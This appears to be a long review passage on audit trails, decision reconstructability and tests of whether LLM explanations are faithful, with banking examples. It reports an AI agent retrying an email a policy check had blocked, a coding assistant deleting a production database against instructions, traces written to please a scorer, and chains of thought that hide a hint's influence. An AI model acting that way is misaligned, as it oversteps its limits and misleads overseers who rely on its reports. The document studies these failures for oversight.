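The measured delays from tracing are small, despite the objection that it makes systems too slow and expensive. EvidenT took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for the original assistant. TRACER made fewer tool calls, which may offset some of the extra work of writing the links. GenProve produces longer outputs, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge a slight delay without giving a figure. Rasheed and colleagues argue that automatic checks take milliseconds per claim and prevent errors that would take up hours of experts' time. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of their own to support it.

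Building the reference takes more work. For GenProve's 22,634 examples, GPT-4o proposed the links, three annotators screened them, and three experts checked them again. ScenarioBench avoids this work by having a rule engine write the gold traces, but the consent problem in the email shows the risk of doing so. A bank could limit the work by having its lawyers write gold traces, including all acceptable routes, for a few hundred questions where an error would be serious. For everyday outputs, it could use checks that need no gold trace, such as whether a link exists and whether the cited clause was among the search results.

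### Traces written for the scorer

A more serious objection is that a system may learn to write traces that score well without any better basis for its decisions. There are already signs of this in Atf and Lewis's proposal for a program that adds the sender-identification clause to a trace whenever the search has retrieved it and the trace lacks it. They expect this to raise completeness to 1.0, but it would do so whether or not the clause played any part in the decision.

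GenProve provides experimental evidence that choosing a model version by provenance F1 alone can favor worse answers. Its normal reward combines the quality of the links with the answer's similarity to a reference answer. When Wei and colleagues removed the similarity term, provenance F1 rose from 51.2% to 60.3%, the highest in the study, but the judge's score fell from 3.14 to 2.71 and BLEU fell from 42.2 to 24.6.

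Traces are still useful despite this objection. If a letter states a deadline and links to the clause that sets it, a reviewer can confirm the deadline regardless of how the model arrived at it. People also write reasons after making up their minds, and a court can still check whether those reasons support the decision. A trace written for the scorer can be adequate for checking a single output, provided the scorer tests whether the evidence supports the claim.

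Such a trace is much less useful for predicting what the system will do next. If the model based its decision on something else, correcting the cited clause will not correct future decisions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid link does not prove the model used the evidence internally.

When preparing their training data, they did remove or mask each cited piece of evidence and evaluate the answer and its provenance again. If neither changed, they discarded the example. Together with the other filters, this left 14,183 of 23,655 candidates. The test makes citations that don't affect the answer less likely, but it also rejects sound ones when the same fact appears twice. If a statute and a regulator's guidance both set a three-day deadline, removing either leaves the answer unchanged, so an answer that correctly cited both would fail. Removing both together would avoid that mistake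 but require many more runs.

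## Whether a decision can be reconstructed from its records

The clause that a letter cites is evidence for the letter's claims, but it doesn't show how the letter was produced. Someone investigating a complaint also needs to know which model version was running, what prompt and retrieved text it received, which tools it called and who had approved its use. A system that logs all of this can still produce a letter that cites no sources.

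Rerunning the system is a poor substitute for a record. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) point out in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that numerical effects and the way servers group requests can change a model's output, even with settings meant to prevent this. They propose saving a "run artifact" instead, containing the starting state, prompt, model version, settings, tool permissions, steps taken, results of any checks and the accepted result. A reviewer can then see why the organisation accepted an output, even if nobody can reproduce it.

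### An audit trail with approvals in it

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends this idea to the whole life of a system, partly to support the kind of logging that Article 12 of the AI Act requires. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank has to work out what was running that day, but many organisations keep this information across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The proposed trail puts it in one chronological log.

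| Type of event | Examples | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Fine-tuning run, evaluation, saved model | Which data and tests came before release |
| Deployment | Rollout to a group of users, new prompt template | What was live when the customer asked |
| Operation | Request metadata, triggered safeguard, incident | Whether a safeguard reacted |
| Governance | Approval, risk waiver, attestation | Who authorised the system, and on what conditions |

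Technical and governance events use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments. The record of a risk waiver, for example, includes the person responsible, the reason, the deployment it covers and any time limit. An investigator can therefore check whether the waiver had expired by the day of the complaint, and a program can flag every deployment with no earlier approval.

To make tampering visible, the log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The fingerprint of each event $e_t$ also depends on the previous fingerprint:

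$$h_t = \text{SHA-256}(e_t,\, h_{t-1})$$

If someone later alters the date of an approval, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and a verification program reports the first mismatch. But a person who controls the whole file could recalculate all the later fingerprints, and deleting the newest entries would also leave a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and external timestamps for stronger protection. A firm whose own staff might want to change the log would need protection like this. Even then, verification would not expose an approval that was false when it was entered.

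Privacy also limits what the bank can recover from the trail. The team's demonstration software stores fingerprints of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. The bank could use a fingerprint to confirm that a customer's copy of the advice is genuine, but not to recover the advice if the customer had kept no copy. It would need to keep the full text and the retrieved passages in a separate log with more restricted access.

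The audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. It can show that a prompt template changed the day before the bad advice, but investigators still have to work out whether the change caused it.

### Recovering a decision property by property

A long log can still omit steps that an auditor needs to see. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an AI agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check had first blocked a different email, that the agent tried again with modified content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without these steps, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy. The paper's framework therefore has separate measures for how many relevant actions the log contains, how many required fields an auditor can recover for each action, and how many phases of the run the log covers.

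*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applies a similar idea to example logs from six toolkits and logging formats for AI agents. A program rated seven properties of a decision in each log as full, partial, missing or opaque (the information exists but outsiders cannot inspect it). Full counts as 1, partial as 0.5 and the others as 0.

| Property | Bedrock | OpenAI | LangSmith | Claude | Vertex | MCP |
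|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy applied | Full | Full | Full | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Operator's identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing |
| Scope of authorisation | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing | Full |
| Model's reasoning | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Action taken | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
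| State afterwards | Full | Full | Missing | Full | Missing | Partial |
| Overall | 85.7% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

An auditor could recover the agent's action from all six example traces, but three don't record the policy behind the action, and none gives access to the model's reasoning. Traces with the same score can also have different gaps. The LangSmith and Claude examples both score 71.4%, but only the LangSmith example would help answer a question about policy, and only the Claude example would help establish what had changed afterwards.

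Each column in the table is based on one hand-made example that comes with Solozobov's own software, so the table does not rank products. The policy may be missing only because whoever wrote the example left it out. Logs from real deployments could be better or worse.

The pilot also includes one real incident, in which an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database in July 2025 despite instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov could recover the action and the operator's identity from public reports, but not the policy or the scope of authorisation. Replit's internal records may contain more.

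### The weakest property limits the whole

A follow-up paper by Solozobov (2026), *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, replaces the simple ratings with a list of required evidence for each property. If $R_p$ is the list for property *p*, and $E_p$ is the part of it that the log contains and links to the decision, then

$$r_p = \frac{|E_p|}{|R_p|}, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_{p \,\in\, \text{required}} r_p$$

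For permission, the list has four items: the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict, and the person or role whose authority was used. A log with three of them scores 0.75. An approval elsewhere in the log counts only if a reviewer can link it to this decision.

The headline score for a claim is the lowest score among the properties that the claim depends on. Suppose an insurer claims that a refund complied with its policy, and its log is complete on seven of eight properties but contains nothing about the policy. The mean score is 0.875 and the minimum is 0. The minimum is the better guide because details about tool calls cannot replace the missing policy. In the pilot, a claim that depends on the policy, the authorisation and the action would score 1 for Bedrock, OpenAI and LangSmith and 0 for the other three. A claim about the model's reasoning would score 0 for all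 six.

Each $r_p$ is still a share, so some averaging remains. A log that lacks only the rule gets 0.75 for permission, even if the whole dispute is about that rule. Solozobov drew up the lists, and nobody has yet tested them against what auditors need.

The released software is cruder than this design. It averages the scores for twelve fields, although gaps in certain fields also limit its verdict. Four test logs scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and the highest score came from an artificial log. Two real public logs both scored 0.458, although one identified no scorer and the other had gaps in its messages and tool calls. Two of the twelve fields do not come from the log, because the operator supplies the purpose of the evaluation and the program adds its own statement of uncertainty. Without these two fields, one of the public logs would fall from 0.458 to 0.35.

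A log field can be present and still prove little. In a constructed example about a payments agent, the log includes the name of a safety monitor, so a check for that name passes, even though the monitor scored only one of three risky steps. It missed a transfer and the deletion of a record.

### Reviewability and traceability levels

Scales with a few ordered levels are quicker to use. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) rates drafts for investment banks from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, one of which combines reviewability and auditability. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) suggests that authors declare how they used AI, including a traceability level from T0 to T4.

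| Level | Reviewability in CM-LRS | Traceability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin opaque, reviewer cannot reproduce it | No record |
| 1 | Partly recoverable with significant effort | Informal notes |
| 2 | Recoverable for some claims only | Prompts or excerpts |
| 3 | Recoverable with effort | Full logs, model identity and intermediate versions |
| 4 | Recoverable for all substantive claims | Independently verifiable origin |
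| 5 | Machine-readable and replayable, with a full audit trail | No such level |

A single level does not show which property is missing. A document with all its prompts, drafts and model versions could reach T3 even if nobody recorded which policy applied or who approved the text. Moving from T3 to T4 requires independent verification, such as signed metadata or records held by a trusted third party. Authors assign the levels themselves, and Xexéo has not tested whether different people would choose the same level.

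CM-LRS partly addresses the problem of the weakest property. For high-stakes work, Ahuja recommends a weighted mean of at least 4 and no dimension below 3. On company profiles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the first condition with an overall average of 4.05 but failed the second, scoring 2.67 for usefulness in making decisions.

The reviewability scores are doubtful because language models assigned them from the task, the source document and the output, without any logs. In Ahuja's worked example, the judge gave a table of bond terms a 5 for reviewability because the table had section references and a clear layout, but the scale reserves a 5 for outputs with a full audit trail. The judge had scored the evidence for the table's claims, which the scale already covers under another dimension, and could not assess how the table was produced.

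Four LLM judges rated the drafts, rather than bankers or compliance staff. Rank correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.94 across the 20 combinations of model and task.

### Reading the reports or the raw documents

Auditors often work from reports that people or systems write about their own work. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested how relying on such reports affects an LLM auditor. Six AI agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw material to receiving goods at a shop. A fault, either a contradictory quantity or a missing record, began at one of the first five steps. Each agent filed a report that could include its observations and the step where it suspected the fault had begun.

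A different model, Qwen3 30B, then had to identify the faulty step. It read either the agents' reports together with the initial documentation, or the raw documentation of the same cases.

| Model behind the agents | Accuracy from reports | Accuracy from raw documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | 63.3% |

An auditor that always named the same step would be right 20% of the time, so the GPT agents' reports were little better than no information. The Claude agents' reports did no overall harm, probably because their suspicions were better. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step 95% of the time, wherever the fault was. In 95% of cases with both sets of reports, the auditor chose a step that some agent had proposed. When no GPT agent had proposed the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases using the reports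 and 60.3% using the raw documentation.

Arslan then deleted only the clause that named the suspected step and left the rest of each report unchanged.

| Agents | Their suspicion | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% |

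"Correct" here means that at least one agent had proposed the true step. Deleting the clause helps when the agents are wrong and hurts when they are right, so the overall effect depends on how often they are wrong. If that share is *q*, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = q\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{correct}}$$

With these figures, deletion improves accuracy once the agents are wrong in about a quarter of cases. The GPT agents were wrong in 60% of cases and the Claude agents in 27%, which is why the Claude agents gained almost nothing overall. For the GPT agents, the formula gives a gain of about 19 points, but the published overall accuracy rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The overall figures may cover a different set of cases.

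Stronger auditors had the same weakness. Deleting the clause raised the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 8.5 to 39.0 points when the agents were wrong. In a simulated software supply chain, Qwen3 gained 47.7 and 61.1 points, with no clear loss when the agents were right. Both settings are artificial, and the original deletion experiment was exploratory. The results did not support the study's pre-registered hypothesis about how shared responsibility affects reporting.

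The auditor also repeated false alarms. In fault-free cases where an agent had reported a problem, it blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time for the GPT agents and 62.6% for the Claude agents. It blamed no one in 7,996 fault-free cases where no agent had reported a problem. Because these cases had no faults to detect, they do not show whether the auditor would detect a real fault that no agent had reported.

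An auditor who reads only summaries may therefore repeat their conclusions, so agreement between the auditor and the summaries is weak evidence that either is right. A firm could store observations and conclusions in separate fields and let the auditor reach a finding before seeing the conclusions. It should also compare a sample of reports with the raw records to estimate how often the conclusions are wrong. Even with the raw records, the auditor still got more than a third of the cases wrong. Arslan tested only language models, and human auditors may be easier or harder to sway.

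### Good records of wrong decisions

A complete log, like a complete trace, does not make an output correct. Mandl and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. If the requirement does not specify whether lower-case letters are acceptable, the agent may write a program that accepts them in one run and a program that rejects them in another. Both programs can pass every test and have a complete run artifact. A reviewer could reconstruct exactly why the firm accepted each program and still not know which one treats customers correctly.

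These studies also do not establish how much work the records save. Ahuja wants experts to be able to verify a draft in minutes rather than hours but did not measure how long verification takes. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future work the study of how auditors use their audit trail, and Solozobov's scores come from a program that counts fields. Measuring audit effort in minutes per claim, as Rasheed and colleagues proposed, would fill part of this gap.

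A direct test would give investigators the same complaints with either an audit trail or the usual scattered files. Researchers would measure how quickly and accurately the investigators worked out which version was live and who had approved it. Speed matters because a system in daily use can generate millions of log entries, so a log could score perfectly on every property and still take days to search.

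## Experiments on whether explanations are faithful and informative

None of the six example logs in Solozobov's pilot gave outsiders access to the model's reasoning. Auditors and customers usually get a written explanation instead, which the model generates like any other text. A reader can judge whether the explanation is clear, relevant and believable, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reasons for the output. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but its explanation cites the applicant's low income, an expert who checks the explanation against the file will probably accept it.

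Experiments can test an explanation because the model can be run again. If a model refuses an application, a tester can change only the postcode and see whether it still refuses. Testers can also rewrite the explanation and see whether the answer changes to match, or give the explanation to someone else and see whether it helps them predict the model's other decisions.

### Changing the input

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. The tester changes one feature of the input, asks the model again and checks whether the explanation mentions that feature. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a version in which a case fails only if the answer changes and the explanation omits the feature:

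$$\text{CT} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i\,(1 - M_i)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is 1 if the answer flips and $M_i$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the changed feature. Siegel and colleagues proposed a correlational version in 2024, which also counts smaller effects. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the shift is half the sum of the changes in these probabilities:

$$D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left|p_{ik} - p'_{ik}\right|, \qquad \text{CCT} = \text{corr}(D_i, M_i)$$

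A high correlation means the explanations tend to mention the features that matter most. Suppose the model refuses a loan with probability 0.80, and its explanation mentions the applicant's income and job. A tester makes four changes, one at a time.

| Change | Probability of refusal afterwards | Shift | Answer flips | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different postcode | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
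| Slightly higher income | 0.55 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| Different job title | 0.78 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Different first name | 0.79 | 0.01 | No | No |

CT is 0.75 and the correlation is −0.15. If the tester adds 16 changes that don't flip the answer, CT rises to 0.95, although the explanation still omits the only feature that reversed the decision. The test saturates when answers rarely flip, because almost any explanation then gets a high score.

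This happened in the experiment on images, which removed one object from each picture and put the same question to eight models before and after. Average CT scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, while the average correlations were only 0.13 to 0.30. In a sample of 500 pictures, removing the object flipped the answer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, in 9.4% of cases when it answered first and explained afterwards. Explanations that never mentioned the object would therefore have scored about 0.91. The model's actual score of 0.96 suggests that it mentioned the object in only about 57% of the cases where the answer flipped, though this estimate is rough because the score comes from the full dataset. Reporting the number of flips and the share of them in which the explanation mentions the object avoids inflating the result with cases where the answer didn't change.

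The correlational version also gives no credit to explanations that repeat the whole input. These always pass the plain test because they mention every feature, but mentions that never vary cannot correlate with the size of the shifts.

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the edited feature. When the team ran pictures through the same editing program without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B still changed 3.6% of its answers. When it reasoned step by step before answering, it changed 8.0%, compared with 13.8% when an object was removed. If an answer changed for a reason unrelated to the object, an explanation that omits the object may be faithful. A bank should therefore run unchanged applications several times to learn how often the decision varies by chance.

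Testers can also remove a whole source and see how the answer changes. In *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a program ranks the sources behind an answer by how similar their text is to the answer and the reasoning steps. Similarity does not prove influence, so the team removed sources and ran the system again. Removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing a low-ranked one. In one example, a career advice system recommended that a student become a policy analyst, but switched to data scientist when the team removed the student's social media profile.

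### Editing the explanation

If an explanation reflects what determines the answer, changing the explanation should change the answer. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) adapted a test of this from Madsen and colleagues. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then change the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, for instance by replacing "the income is too low" with "the income is sufficient". In a new session, they give the model the original question and the edited explanation. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

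Switching shows that a text can change the model's answer, but not that the original explanation determined the original answer. A model that follows any explanation it is given would pass the test, while a model that detected the conflict between the edited explanation and the application would fail, although a bank would want that behaviour. The test therefore partly measures how easily someone could manipulate the system.

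Editing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more informative than editing an explanation written afterwards, because the earlier text was present when the model chose the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut such reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a lot between tasks. A result from arithmetic problems may therefore not hold for loan decisions.

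### Predicting other decisions

A good explanation should also help its reader anticipate what the model will do next. To measure this, a predictor, who can be a person or another model, sees one decision and guesses the model's decisions in similar cases. The predictor does this with and without the explanation. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, then

$$\text{simulatability gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

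Suppose the predictor knows that the bank's model refused one applicant and guesses the model's decisions on ten similar ones. Six guesses are right without the explanation and eight with it, so the gain is 0.20. The explanation fixed two of the four errors, so the normalised gain is 0.50. If the explanation cites income but the decisions depend on postcode, the predictor might get only five right. The gain would then be −0.10 and the normalised gain −0.25.

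Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects including heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, both cases came from real data and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Five models acted as predictors. The table shows the predictors' average accuracy, in percent, for five of the 18 models.

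| Model explaining itself | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information. The largest gain came from a model with only four billion parameters, so size matters little above a modest level. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and models as predictors and also found positive results.

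Part of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change too often. When the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest predictors gained only about five points, or 23% to 24% of the possible gain, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three. A capable reader may therefore learn less from these explanations than the averages suggest.

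Explanations from other models worked almost as well as self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the difference as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes kept roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of it comes from information another competent model could also provide, such as that heart disease becomes more likely with age.

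Explanations can also mislead in individual cases even when they help on average. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30%, so its explanations hurt prediction more than they helped. On income prediction, the risk of a misleading explanation rose when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did.

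### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

The evidence is much less favourable for open-ended tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches models' responses for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. Most of the prompts came from real chats. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

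The team then trained models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to predictors, who judged whether a particular edit would change the response. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions. The team also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. These models improved, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no evidence of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report.

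The different tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A patient record has a short list of features, and the predictor already knows which ones have changed. In a conversation, the cause may be a variable name or a turn of phrase that nobody would think to mention. Karvonen and colleagues also looked specifically for surprising behaviour, which should be harder to explain than a routine diagnosis. A bank's structured credit decisions are more like the patient records, while free-form advice to customers is more like the conversations.

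In either case, an organisation that can query its model can test the edit directly instead of relying on the explanation. A complete investigation in this study cost about one to two dollars.

### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A customer can use the explanation "You would have received the loan with an income of €32,000", and a tester can check it by resubmitting the application with that income to see whether the model approves it. The change in income should also be as small as possible. An income of €1 million might reverse the decision too, but the customer would learn very little from that.

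Models have trouble proposing changes that are both small and sufficient to reverse their answers. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues describe a trade-off between these requirements in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). By default, models usually propose changes that reverse the answer but are so large that the reversal is trivial. The models did not predict how they would respond to a change before proposing it, and prompting them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

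Larger models may be better at editing a text to change their own label for it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, with one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model labelled a text, edited it to change the label, and then labelled the edited version. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that succeeded. Most edits stayed close to the original text, so the trade-off between changing the label and keeping the edit small was less severe in this study.

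When one prompt told the model to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's own label less often. An evaluator who only compared the edits with human judgement would have chosen this prompt, even though it produced less faithful explanations.

### Influences that the reasoning omits

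Many recent models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Researchers test whether it is faithful by adding a hint to the question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

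*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

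These figures depend heavily on the grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three graders on the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first was a program that searched for telltale phrases. The second added a panel of LLM judges for the cases the program missed. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the percentage each grader counted as faithful.

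| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth and third. Much of the disagreement arises because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. A model might write "the professor suggests B, but I will work this out myself", calculate badly and choose B. A phrase search counts this as faithful, but a stricter judge may not. On hints about someone's opinion, the panel passed 883 cases that Claude failed, and the reverse happened only twice. A firm that compares published rates should therefore check that the studies used the same grader.

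The answer shown to the user often omits what the chain of thought contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4%, the chain of thought referred to the hint but the visible answer did not. Both referred to it in 32.4% and neither did in 11.8%. This may be because final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Auditors therefore have a reason to keep the chain of thought in the log, since the letter to the customer would usually not mention the hint's influence.

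Hint tests can also run out of usable cases, because they count only answers that follow the hint, and newer models are less likely to follow it. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal. If only a handful of answers were influenced, that would show that the model resists hints, but even a high faithfulness rate among those answers would show very little about how honestly it explains other decisions.

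### LExT

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility and faithfulness in a single score for medical explanations. Plausibility, *P*, is the average of correctness (similarity to an expert's explanation, with extra weight on shared medical terms) and consistency across repeated and reworded questions. Faithfulness, *F*, is the average of three tests. One checks whether the explanation can answer questions derived from it, another rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the last removes key words from the input to see whether the model recognises that information is missing. The final score is the harmonic mean:

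$$\text{LExT} = \frac{2PF}{P + F}$$

The LExT score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, so it stays low if either is low. On QPain, a set of questions about pain treatment, Gemma 7B had the highest plausibility of the six models at 0.79, but its faithfulness was only 0.23. Its LExT score was 0.36, whereas a plain average would have been 0.51. Llama 3 8B came first with a plausibility of 0.76, a faithfulness of 0.58 and a LExT score of 0.66. On both datasets, one of the three general models scored highest, ahead of all three medical models.

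Plausibility is less informative than it looks, because consistency is nearly always close to 1. Shailya and colleagues calculate consistency as 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores, which is small because the scores lie between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a model's explanation went from coherent text to gibberish and its similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.32, but the consistency of those two runs would still be above 0.9. A model that gave the same useless explanation every time would have a consistency of 1 and therefore a plausibility of at least 0.50.

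The faithfulness tests also have gaps. One checks whether questions about an explanation can be answered from the explanation itself, which depends on how coherent it is, and a coherent explanation can be false. In the test that removes key words, the medical model Meditron had the second-highest score on QPain, 0.59, because it tends to answer "Unknown" whether or not those words are removed. The published totals also don't always match their components. Llama's three results on QPain average 0.46, not the published 0.58, although Llama would still rank first with the lower figure.

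### When the tests disagree

Dhaini and colleagues compared LExT's faithfulness measure with their explanation-editing test on the same explanations. The two gave conflicting labels in about half of the cases. Some of the conflict may come from the way the team turned LExT's scores into labels, counting only the top quarter as faithful. If the editing test passes a share *p* of the explanations and the two tests are unrelated, they will disagree in a share of

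$$0.25\,(1-p) + 0.75\,p = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

This is exactly half if the editing test passes half of the explanations. The cut-off therefore makes frequent disagreement likely, but the result gives little reason to think the tests measure the same thing.

The choice of test also affected accuracy when Dhaini and colleagues used each one to select explanations as examples for models solving maths problems. Compared with random selection, LExT's measure lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, and the editing test lowered it by 40.5.

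Some faithfulness measures rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models, using an outside criterion to predict which model was more faithful. All the measures distinguished the models, but one that blocks parts of the model's attention ranked them in the opposite order to the prediction. A significant difference between two models is therefore not enough to validate a measure.

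Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. An explanation that lists all twelve features of an application mentions whatever changed the answer, but it doesn't show someone predicting the system's decisions which feature matters. A firm should choose the test that matches how people will use the explanation. If a regulator asks whether postcodes affect refusals, changing the postcode is the most direct test. If staff use explanations to predict the system's decisions, simulatability gain is a better choice.

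### Empty deferrals in a simulated bank

When a model defers a case to a person, its explanation has to tell the reviewer what is missing and what would settle the matter. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, propose two metrics for this. They work at the Santander AI Lab, part of the Santander banking group, and tested Llama 3.1 70B on 300 artificial banking cases. A checklist scores each deferral from 0 to 1 on whether it names details of the case (*s*), explains why they prevent a decision (*e*) and states what would resolve it (*b*). For *n* deferrals,

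$$\text{CDL} = \frac{\text{deferrals with } s < 0.3 \text{ or } e < 0.3}{n}, \qquad \text{DIU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i\, e_i\, b_i)^{1/3}$$

The cosmetic deadlock rate (CDL) is the share of deferrals that are essentially empty, and deferral information utilisation (DIU) measures the average content of deferrals. One deferral contained a request for further review "due to the complexity of the situation" and a mention of unspecified risk factors. This deferral scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, so it counted as empty and contributed 0.28 to DIU.

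The checklist matches words, so it is easy to satisfy. Adding "specifically" to that deferral would raise *s* by 0.10 to 0.35, and the deferral would no longer count as empty. The metrics also don't test faithfulness, because a deferral can cite a detailed reason that had no influence on the decision.

When the bank's policy was only in the prompt, 27% of the deferrals were empty. The team then added fixed rules outside the model, along with other controls. Under one rule, a program defers any case with less than 15% of the required information and fills in a template with the exact figures. With these changes, CDL fell from 0.273 to 0.074 and DIU rose from 0.298 to 0.766.

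The templates account for the improvement. The team gave every template deferral a perfect score without applying the checklist, so each one automatically lowered CDL and raised DIU. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty, which is no better than the original 27%. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because a DIU of 0.766 means that templates made up at most 76.6% of the deferrals, in which case no more than 32% of the model's own could have been empty. Even so, the results show no clear improvement in what the model wrote.

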